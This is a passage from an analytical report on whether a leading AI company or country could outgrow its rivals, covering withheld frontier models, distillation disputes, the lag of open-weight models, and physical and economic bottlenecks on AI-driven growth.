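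Davidson's company has other ways to keep its lead. It could lobby for regulation that suits it, or sabotage rivals' work, for example with cyberattacks. It might then keep its monopoly for months or years while it fought antitrust cases, warned politicians that breaking it up would damage the economy, and made the government dependent on its services. By then it would control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. It would still have to acquire most of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up, and Davidson doubts this step most. He thinks a company outgrowing the rest of the world is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". He later added that he had underrated the chance, because the AI available after a burst of self-improvement would be much more capable than the AI that started it.

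### Selling the second-best model

A company in this position might not sell its best model. Hanson's UberTool sold a few minor patents and kept the rest. In comments on Davidson's essay, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, described a milder version in which the leader keeps its best AI for its own use and sells the second-best. Customers still buy it because the best model competitors can offer is much worse.

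A company can sell a weaker model to pay for chips while using a stronger, unreleased one to develop its successor. Customers and competitors cannot study the stronger model or train on its answers. Withholding it reduces sales by an amount that depends on the competition. If a rival releases an equally good model, customers will leave. A company can therefore withhold its best model without losing many sales only if it has a comfortable lead or its rivals are withholding theirs too.

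Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the leading company to have less and less reason to release its models. Releasing a model slows work on the next one, because the company must build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills that don't help AI research, such as designing slides. The extra sales may look small compared with the reward for being first to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Faster progress also makes any delay matter more. If research speeds up tenfold, a model held back for three months is ahead of the public one by what would take two and a half years at today's pace.

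The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is one public example of withholding. Anthropic kept the model from general use because its capabilities had jumped so far, particularly in finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how it gave the model to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, along with some requests that could help others copy Fable 5 through distillation (training another model on its outputs). A small group of approved users received a version with fewer restrictions.

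This is poor evidence of a plan to monopolise AI, because the restriction was brief and the launch partners included Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft. But it showed that a provider can sell one model in two strengths, decide who gets the stronger one, and make copying harder, for reasons many people find sensible.

By November the gap was harder to explain as a short delay. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff said they were worried about safety, but permanently withholding the models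 would have the same effect on the market whatever the motive. For now, two companies are holding back strong models, which fits a race between two leaders better than a monopoly, but outsiders can no longer judge from public models how close the race is.

### When the larger economy grows faster

Most of Davidson's essay is about countries. A country's lead could grow through its whole economy, without any one company controlling the best models. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that both grow at 3 percent a year keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks growth could become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then spend its output on making more of these workers, which would produce more output to pay for still more. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect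 AI to speed up growth very much.

The simplest version makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If *Y* is output and *k* is a constant, the growth rate is *kY*. An economy that starts at *Y*₀ then has, after *t* years, an output of

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Suppose two economies that do not trade start at 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001. The first initially grows at 6 percent a year and the second at 4 percent.

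| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger economy pulls ahead because it reaches the steep part of the curve first, even though the two have equally good technology and work equally hard. A few months after year 16, the formula gives it infinite output, which is impossible, so the curve can describe only a limited period before land, energy or the laws of physics slow growth down. Whether the leader gets far enough ahead in that period depends on how fast growth can become. Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it.

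Davidson then considers four objections, starting with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would act as one economy with three quarters of output, and they would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since a rise comparable to Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

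Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on specialised steps in several other countries. Davidson replies that a leader could put up with a temporary loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But his example assumes that the leader suffers no more than everyone else, and a country that lost its supply of chips might suffer much more.

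Davidson considers diffusion, the spread of technology from its first users to others, a strong objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and Davidson thinks that OpenAI made systems like its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing. Physical products are even harder to protect, because a foreign buyer can take a robot apart. American companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by helping German engineers build robots in German factories, which would put the robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own citizens richer. Davidson concludes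 that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks this might happen if allied democracies extended their export controls on chips, or if a small group seized power.

Kokotajlo thinks that diffusion will be much weaker than this, partly for reasons he gave in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, a copy that took six months to make would be 50 years of ordinary progress behind. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the important knowledge, leaving few people to bribe or hire away. Davidson objected that followers would have AI too, and that copying a product should speed up at least as much as inventing one. Kokotajlo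 replied that he meant the months when only the leader has superintelligence. Davidson then accepted that a follower with much weaker AI might well be too slow, but he expected followers to catch up if software progress levelled off with years of factory building still to come.

They agree more than they first seem to. Davidson's objection holds if followers can buy or build AI nearly as good as the leader's, because diffusion then speeds up along with everything else, but it mostly fails if followers are six months behind during a very fast burst of progress. We can learn little about the second case from today's record of copying, because human researchers have done much of the work for both leaders and followers.

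Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc that would outgrow everyone else, because it would set a precedent that could be used against them. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. But Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a single country need not worry because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

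The argument is harder to apply to a company. A company is better coordinated than a country, so it can more easily refuse sales that would help others copy its technology. But it starts far below half of world output, and under the formula above, a small economy that cuts itself off falls further behind. A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI to have any chance of outgrowing everyone else.

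### Governments as a check and as a cause

Governments are the main outside obstacle to such a monopoly, but they could also create one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares three kinds of organisation that might first build AI as capable as people: a private company, a single government and a group of governments. The company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force and can monitor it and take it over. Christiano similarly thought in 2014 that a state was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing everyone else's.

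Antitrust law is a gentler remedy. Authorities could stop a leader from buying its rivals, or challenge contracts that gave it most of the world's chips. But American law does not forbid a monopoly won by making a better product, and a court case can easily take longer than the months Davidson's company would need. Merger rules could even help the leader. If two trailing companies wanted to combine their chips and researchers to catch up, their merger could raise the concentration index enough for the authorities to presume that it would harm competition.

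A licensing system would let the government set conditions before a company trained or used a powerful model. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel would also require public access to the model for at least 90 days of that time. His rule would make it much harder to keep the best model private, and competitors could see how capable it was. The leader would not have to help them, though, because Patel would allow the public version to refuse requests for advanced AI research.

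Other licence conditions could reduce the number of providers. In the earlier Cournot example, if security rules and safety tests raised each firm's fixed cost from 300 to 550, the market would have room for two firms instead of four. The rules might still be worth having, but the largest companies would probably find them easiest to comply with.

Nationalisation, too, could increase or reduce competition. A government that took over the leading company could license its models to several firms, or it could merge all the laboratories into one national project and create a monopoly. Military fears favour a merger. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. That coalition defeated one of the world's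 largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if progress were very fast. A government that believed this would be reluctant to leave the technology with a private company, and perhaps equally reluctant to let several companies sell it.

Forethought expects governments to step in if a private company pulls away first, and worries that they would set up the resulting project hastily and without other countries. If one project might become a world government, Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares and an agreement that expires after some years. That would also be a monopoly, but several governments would share control. Other countries could pressure a single national project by threatening war, or refusing to supply parts for making chips, unless they received a copy of the model. A coalition that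 included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure.

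## The case that capability spreads and no provider keeps control

A company with the best model, or a government that has taken the company over, can charge a high price only while nobody else offers something similar. Many investors and economists expect that period to stay short because they think AI models are becoming commodities, goods like wheat or petrol that buyers treat as the same whoever makes them. In August, Fortune (2026) published the argument that as models become interchangeable, a company's advantage will depend less on its model. In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach expects even AI that matches people at everything to become a commodity. Several companies would have it at roughly the same time, and competition would push its price down toward marginal cost, so most of the gain would go to users such as engineering firms.

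Suppose checking a contract is worth $10 to a law firm and the computing costs $1. If five models do the job equally well, none of their owners can charge much above cost, and somebody else gets most of the remaining $9. If chips are scarce, the cloud company can raise its price. If chips are plentiful but one legal application holds all the firm's documents, the maker of that application can charge more. If chips are plentiful and the firm can easily switch applications, the firm keeps most of the $9.

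This case depends on rivals being able to match a good model soon after it appears. They can do so by reading research, hiring staff, taking advantage of falling costs, downloading published weights or copying a model's answers. A leader can make each of these harder, but doing so has disadvantages for the leader.

### Ideas, people and falling costs

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. A company can stop publishing, but many researchers want credit for their work and may prefer an employer that lets them publish it. Secrecy also doesn't stop others from discovering the same idea independently. Some developers release their models openly, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, distinguishes open-weight developers from open-source ones such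 as the research institute Ai2, which also release their training data and code. Makers of the strongest open models usually release less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the complete data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires.

Staff who leave take knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in 2023. After what the research firm SemiAnalysis calls the "Mistral exodus", Meta still released Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier. Departures can therefore create a competitor without seriously weakening the company that loses the staff. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a rival, so a leading company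 there has to rely on high pay, confidentiality agreements and strict limits on who can see what information. Those limits slow research, because people cannot build on results they cannot see.

Costs fall even if nobody leaks anything. *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?* (lesbarclays) cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that better algorithms alone raise efficiency four- to tenfold a year. If training costs fell fourfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $250 million in a year and about $63 million in two. Customers see a similar fall in prices. In March, *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compared a small Qwen model from Alibaba with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about six months old. Qwen matched Claude on selected benchmarks and cost $0.10 per million tokens of input, while Claude cost $3.00. (A token is a short piece of text, often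 part of a word.) The selected benchmarks may overstate Qwen's quality, but at a thirtieth of the price it could be somewhat worse than Claude and still be better value.

A leading provider cannot stop the cost of matching its existing models from falling, since chip makers sell better processors to everyone and other researchers find many of the same shortcuts. But it can use the same savings to train a better model. The cost of competing at the frontier can therefore keep rising even as the cost of matching last year's model falls quickly.

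### Published weights

An open-weight release gives competitors the finished model. Users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A leading company can keep its own weights private but cannot stop others from publishing theirs, unless it persuades a government to ban such releases. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have taken cheap models away from American businesses, while foreign companies could have kept using and improving them.

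Publishing a model's weights can help a company that is short of chips. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines, so it could spread much further than Moonshot's data centres allowed.

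### The dispute over distillation

A company that keeps its model's weights private still has to sell the model's answers, and competitors can train on those answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used this method, called distillation, in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. The examples could then train any number of other models without the expensive o1 having to solve the problems again. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents and found that distillation had moved from universities into ordinary industrial use.

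Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. In April 2026, the White House accused China of industrial-scale copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying the copying let foreign companies release models that only appear to match American ones. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

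Three American agencies made the charge in more detail in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the requests. They call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

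The volume of copied text does not show how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Some of the agencies' claims also fit poorly with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. According to Epoch AI, those two came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 appeared in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it could not have used them for the original R1, the model that first alarmed American companies. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, which appeared less than six weeks after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. If the agencies are right, a competitor can use a new model's answers very quickly, but that data probably entered only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot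 could have copied older models for longer.

The agencies recommend that American companies try to prevent distillation by watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing what they learn, and subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers. But a large, honest customer that sends thousands of automated requests can look much like a copier, and a company that secretly gave such a customer worse answers would damage its own business. The surest defence is to keep the best model off the market, but the company would then lose the revenue from selling it.

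According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### How far behind are the open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

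The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. It grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open model. A gap measured on release day is therefore smaller than the gap users experience on average. For example, if an open model appears 60 days behind and no better one follows for 120 days, the gap grows from 60 to 180 days and averages 120.

Averaged over every day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on its capability index, or eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both the open and the closed scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent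 of these samples, which is a generous test. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap in 2026 grows to six months.

The choice of test questions makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models are roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on them, as Epoch AI plausibly suggests. The private figure is probably the better guide for a customer whose own problems appear in no public test.

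The gap also varies between skills. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. That same month, American and British government institutes tested its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that requires models to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2. UK AISI put the gap in such skills at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It has since found that K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performs about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, so the gap there was about five months.

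In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a trend line through one overall index and found that the gap would reach zero on December 3. He doubted the result because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On December 3, Raschka found a gap of 93 days. Raschka used a different index from the same company, so this is not an exact test of the forecast, but open models had clearly not caught up.

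All these figures leave out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept private, so the gap between the leaders' best models and the models anyone can download is larger than measured.

### Gahntz's four scenarios

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), an analysis for European policymakers, describes four possible AI markets, based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

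| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Where value goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Computing infrastructure, with an opening for application makers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general-purpose work | Low | Firms with private data and close ties to a particular industry |
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier providers |

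Generic AI resembles the market for medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, companies' output is interchangeable, as with oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce it. Big AI is close to Amodei's forecast of three or four providers, and Gahntz thinks it is the only scenario that would justify the high valuations of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

He expects the suppliers of chips and computing to gain in all four because every model needs them to run. In Big AI, each generation of models needs more computing than the last. In Brent Crude AI, newcomers cannot afford the infrastructure. When models are cheap or specialised, many more companies can make them, but those companies still use the same few clouds and chip designers. Cheap models may increase total spending on computing. *Open vs. closed models*, an analysis by the asset manager Vontobel, compares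 this to coal in the 19th century, when more efficient use led people to burn more of it.

So far the money has gone where Gahntz expects. The consultancy BCG finds that the biggest winners of the boom are companies that supply its physical foundation, such as chip designers and makers of memory and gas turbines. SpaceX's chips also kept their value. According to *The Warring States Period*, the company had computing capacity to spare for Anthropic and Alphabet because its own Grok models had stopped being competitive.

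History gives less support to the word "always". AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* looks at railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines and finds that the companies that built the capacity rarely kept the profit. In the late 1990s, telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. But chips are still scarce. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that in 2025 AI processors took 9 percent of the output of one of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and projects that they will take 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the cloud companies hold contracts with TSMC that a newcomer could not quickly match. Gahntz's conclusion holds while that shortage lasts. If the industry builds too much, suppliers could do as badly as the telecoms companies did, and application makers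 and users would benefit from cheap computing.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A follower that is always four months behind may never reach the best customers. Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. Suppose each month's progress makes possible new work for which customers will pay $1 billion a month, and open models can do the same work four months later. The leading companies are then the only suppliers of the last four months' new work, which brings in $4 billion a month. If progress speeds up and each month adds $3 billion, that revenue rises to $12 billion a month with the same four-month gap. The revenue could also shrink to almost nothing, even with a gap of a year, if customers decided that older models were good enough.

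Anthropic earned a wide margin on serving customers in the first half of 2026, when open models were about four months behind on Epoch AI's measure. The chip shortage may explain some of that margin, but many customers clearly paid extra rather than wait for a cheaper model that was roughly as good. Each advantage was temporary, but Anthropic could spend the money on data centres or acquisitions that would last longer.

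Leading companies can also try to make their products harder to replace than their models. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that they will move into applications for this reason, which could lock business customers in. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans expects that in some uses a model will do the whole job, and in others it will be only a component in a product that somebody else designs and supports. In the second case, the product's maker can switch models and keep most of the profit. Direct contact with users may also help the model's owner. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert identifies continuous training on user feedback as the first technical area that closed companies could dominate. An open-weight developer sees much less of this feedback because other people run its models.

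Someone also has to pay for the open models. According to Vontobel, their makers earn money from hosting, hardware or advertising, or serve a national strategy. A company can decide that these reasons no longer justify publishing its models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. By October, however, Lambert's lecture listed Muse among the open-weight families. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service.

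One company's decision to stop publishing its models would matter less if several others were publishing models of similar quality. Amazon became an American addition to that group when it released Ergo on December 1, but Ergo was about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, the gap on Raschka's measure would have been close to six months instead of three.

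## The case that the physical world sets the pace

A company that stays a few months ahead of its rivals has a few months to do things they cannot yet do. Many people who study science and production doubt that it could change much in the physical world in that time, even if its AI were far more intelligent than any person. Cells would still take about a day to divide and concrete weeks to reach full strength, and hospitals would still want evidence before they trusted a new tool. On this view, a better model speeds up the thinking in a project but not the rest of the work.

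### Thinking and waiting

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He introduced it in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. Kelly was responding to people who expected a "singularity", a burst of progress too fast for humans to follow. In one of their scenarios, a superhuman AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later, a courier delivers the parts of a microscopic machine that can build better machines. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

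Kelly thought nobody could cure ageing or achieve nuclear fusion just by reading existing research, because many of the necessary facts are still unknown. Someone has to run experiments to find them, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. He accepted that AI would speed up science and that a simulated cell could run faster than a real one. But somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells, which would still live at their usual pace.

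Kelly probably underrated how much people can learn by thinking about old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without any new measurement. His theory also predicted how much the sun bends starlight, but astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test that. Similarly, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, but it learned to do so from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

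To illustrate Kelly's argument, suppose a project takes 60 days of thought followed by 40 days of physical work. If an AI thinks ten times as fast as the people it replaces, the project takes 46 days instead of 100. Even if the AI thinks instantly, the project takes 40 days, so faster thinking can make it at most 2.5 times faster. In general, if physical work takes up a fraction *h* of the original time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/*h*. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an engineer who pointed out that extra processors cannot speed up the parts of a program that must run in sequence.

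The calculation assumes that the physical work will always take 40 days. People who expect faster change dispute this. If the 40 days consist of eight five-day experiments, a planner might see that five are unnecessary, perhaps because a simulation already gives their results. The other three take 15 days, which makes the whole project 6.7 times faster. Or, if no experiment depends on another's result, a laboratory with eight sets of equipment could run them all at once and finish in five days, making the project 20 times faster than it was originally. But planning and money cannot shorten a chain of steps that have to happen in order, so three five-day experiments that each depend on the previous result will take 15 days however many laboratories are available.

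### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei assumes that a very large number of brilliant AI systems already exist, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," and lists five things that could limit their progress.

One limit on a digital intelligence is the speed of the outside world. Animal experiments can take months and human studies years, because researchers have to wait for bodies to respond. Another limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are also too complex to predict. When three stars orbit one another, a tiny error in their measured positions grows until the forecast is useless, so even a vastly better computer could predict only slightly further ahead. Human constraints include the laws that require clinical trials, and the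 regulations and fears that Amodei blames for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Physical laws also impose limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

Some of these limits are easier to change than others. A legislature can rewrite the rules for trials, and a bigger accelerator would give the physicists more data, but nobody can change the speed of light. Amodei expects the limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time. Researchers might, for example, learn to study in a dish of cells what they can now study only in live animals. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, goes further and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways around most of these bottlenecks. That is fair, but a company with a short lead needs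 to find those ways quickly.

Amodei compares tasks using an idea from economics, the marginal return to an input, which is the extra output from one more unit of that input when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. It would help a great deal with a difficult proof, but hardly at all with waiting to see whether a tumour shrinks.

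He thinks the returns in biology are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind it, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it as an editing tool. The example may make discovery look too easy. We remember CRISPR because it worked, but biologists have had many other ideas that seemed just as promising until an experiment ruled them out. A more intelligent researcher would need fewer of those experiments, but would probably still need some.

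Amodei forecasts that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These positions are consistent, even though the average rate is the same, because research involves a fixed delay. A line of research that needs three years of experiments in sequence fits into a decade but not into a year. Running hundreds of such lines side by side would increase what scientists learn without making any of the results arrive sooner.

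The delay matters more than the total to a company with a lead of a few months. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could realistically take about a year from start to finish, so a company three months ahead would earn nothing from the drug before its rivals had equally good AI. But it could still gain a lasting advantage from a patent, because drug companies usually file patents before they begin human trials, and a rival that found the same molecule three months later would be too late. Slow physical work therefore gives followers little protection wherever a company can claim an asset before doing most of that work.

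### When extra intelligence stops helping

Faster thinking can also let a company attempt more projects, so it helps to look at output as well as time. Let *C* be the amount of thought available and *P* the amount of physical input, such as laboratories, machines and materials. If the two are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, output might follow the formula

output = 1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*).

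With *C* = *P* = 1, output is 1. Doubling *C* raises it to 1.33, and a tenfold increase raises it to 1.82. As *C* grows without limit, 0.5/*C* approaches zero and output approaches 2, so even unlimited thought only doubles output. The marginal return falls quickly. Going from one unit of thought to two adds 0.33, while going from ten to eleven adds about 0.015. Once thought is unlimited, output can double again only if the laboratories, machines and materials double.

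The height of this ceiling depends on how easily thought can replace physical input. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. If the price of thought falls by 1 percent relative to the price of physical inputs, firms will use about *σ* percent more thought for each unit of physical input. The general formula is

output = [*a* × *C*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *a*) × *P*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)),

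where *a* is the weight on thought. Setting both *a* and *σ* to one half gives the simpler formula above. When *σ* is below 1, the power on *C* is negative, so the first term disappears as *C* grows, and output approaches *P* × (1/(1 − *a*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)). When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *C*^*a* × *P*^(1−*a*), which has no ceiling, and there is none at higher values either.

*P* is 1 and *a* is one half throughout the table. The last column gives the share of income that the suppliers of thought would receive in a competitive market, where each input earns what its last unit adds to output.

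| *σ* | Output, *C* = 10 | Output, *C* = 100 | Ceiling | Thought's share of income, *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8 | 18% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none | 91% |

If thought is a poor substitute for physical inputs, a hundredfold increase in the amount of thought makes it so cheap that the owners of factories, laboratories and land receive nearly all the income. The income goes instead to the companies that supply the AI if thought is a good substitute.

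An AI company can gain economic power without raising total output, by buying existing factories. If the elasticity of substitution is low, those factories become more valuable as thought becomes plentiful, and their owners will ask a higher price. The leading company would therefore do best to buy before the owners realize how much its AI will raise the factories' value.

Better planning and simulation let thought replace some physical work, which amounts to a higher *σ*. An engineer who can simulate fifty wing shapes may need to build one prototype instead of ten. The elasticity also tends to rise with the time available. Better software cannot reduce the steel a car factory needs for this week's cars, but over ten years the factory's designers might produce a much lighter car. A company trying to use a brief lead is therefore likely to face a lower ceiling than an economy that has decades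 to adjust.

### Weak links and economic growth

Baumol's cost disease is a long-standing example in economics of slow tasks holding back fast ones. In the 1960s, William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when it was written. Factory workers now produce far more than they used to, and their wages have risen. Orchestras have to raise wages too, or their players will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As this effect spreads, activities that improve slowly take up a larger share of spending and slow the growth of the whole economy.

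Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, the output of automated tasks becomes cheap and plentiful, and the tasks left to people limit total output. Growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and new ideas.

Charles Jones calls the limiting tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. He points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

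Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much weak links matter. They first suppose that AI does everything software now does in the American economy, with infinite productivity. Software accounts for about 2 percent of output. Output rises by about 2 percent in total if *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at their preferred value of 0.3. They then extend the assumption to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output rises by just under a fifth if *σ* is 0.3 and by half if it is 0.5, but more than triples if it is 0.75.

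These figures hold everything else constant, including the work that remains. Jones and Tonetti therefore add a second model, in which better machines take over more tasks, including research, and the extra research produces better machines. How fast this happens depends on how quickly machines improve compared with people.

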